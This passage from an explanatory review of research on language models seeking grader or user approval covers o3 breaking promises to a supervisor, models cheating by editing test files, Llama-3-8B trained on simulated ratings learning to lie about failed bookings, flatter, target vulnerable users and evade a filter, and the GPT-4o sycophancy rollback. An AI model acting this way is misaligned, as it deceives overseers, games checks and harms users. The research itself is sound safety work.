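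In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
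|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the increases.

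Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing the assumption behind the 2016 argument, and it counts against extending Turner's conclusion to language models. It counts less against his essay, which excluded such models and suggested that broad training might reinforce thinking about reward. The study doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose. Following the grader's preferred style also falls far short of seizing control of the reward.

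The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have affected more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer in the early model, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

In a case outside such experiments, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in an attack during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

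### Models trained on users' ratings

Williams and colleagues studied training on feedback from people whom the model can influence. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on conversations that users, simulated by other language models, had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

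| Situation | What earns a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encouragement | Encourage the habit |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Hearing that it worked | Lie, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
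| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the view |

In the booking case, the model misleads the supervisor about the state. In the third, it influences what the user does, and therefore how the user feels when rating the rest of the conversation.

In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everybody else proper advice. It still did this when the background details didn't describe those users as gullible.

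This failure would look small under the 2017 measure of regret. If proper advice is worth 1 and harmful encouragement is worth 0, the average loss is only 0.02 per conversation. But all of the loss falls on the users who are easiest to harm. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference between this model and the original.

The model need not have planned to get a good rating. The training method found answers with better ratings through random variation, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so it doesn't settle whether the model had any aim involving ratings.

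The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers designed their reactions so that harmful answers could be rewarded. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users could plausibly react this way. They also point to a separate study in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

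### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

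OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. But this test wasn't an independent check on the new reward, because both depended on whether users were pleased. The case is a practical example of many reports sharing one source of error. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users' response was positive.

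This incident was not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no evidence that the model was planning to win approval. Rewarding agreeable answers would be enough to explain what happened.

### Which remedies did these studies test?

None of these studies evaluates the consistency test, quantilisation or the 2017 form of decoupled feedback. Africa and Ting use "decoupling" to mean removing the model's control over its reward, not giving it feedback about other states. The closest experiments on trained networks test two related ideas, decoupled approval (in REALab) and MONA.

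Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. The REALab agent with a tampering penalty had evaded its detector in a similar way.

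Quantilisation would limit this kind of training only if developers used it for few rounds. Training a model to imitate the best-rated tenth of its answers makes a harmful answer at most 10 times as likely as it was before. But if developers repeat this on each new model's answers, the limit rises tenfold every round and soon becomes too high to restrict the model. Williams and colleagues used a different training method, but they also trained each new version on the previous version's answers.

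The 2016 consistency test might now have two beliefs to compare, at least in models like o3. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues quote, the late version recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then predicts that the grader would fail an honest answer because the code wouldn't pass its tests, and it makes the promise and breaks it. These are roughly the beliefs that the test compares. But the test needs the beliefs that determine what the model does, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal them.
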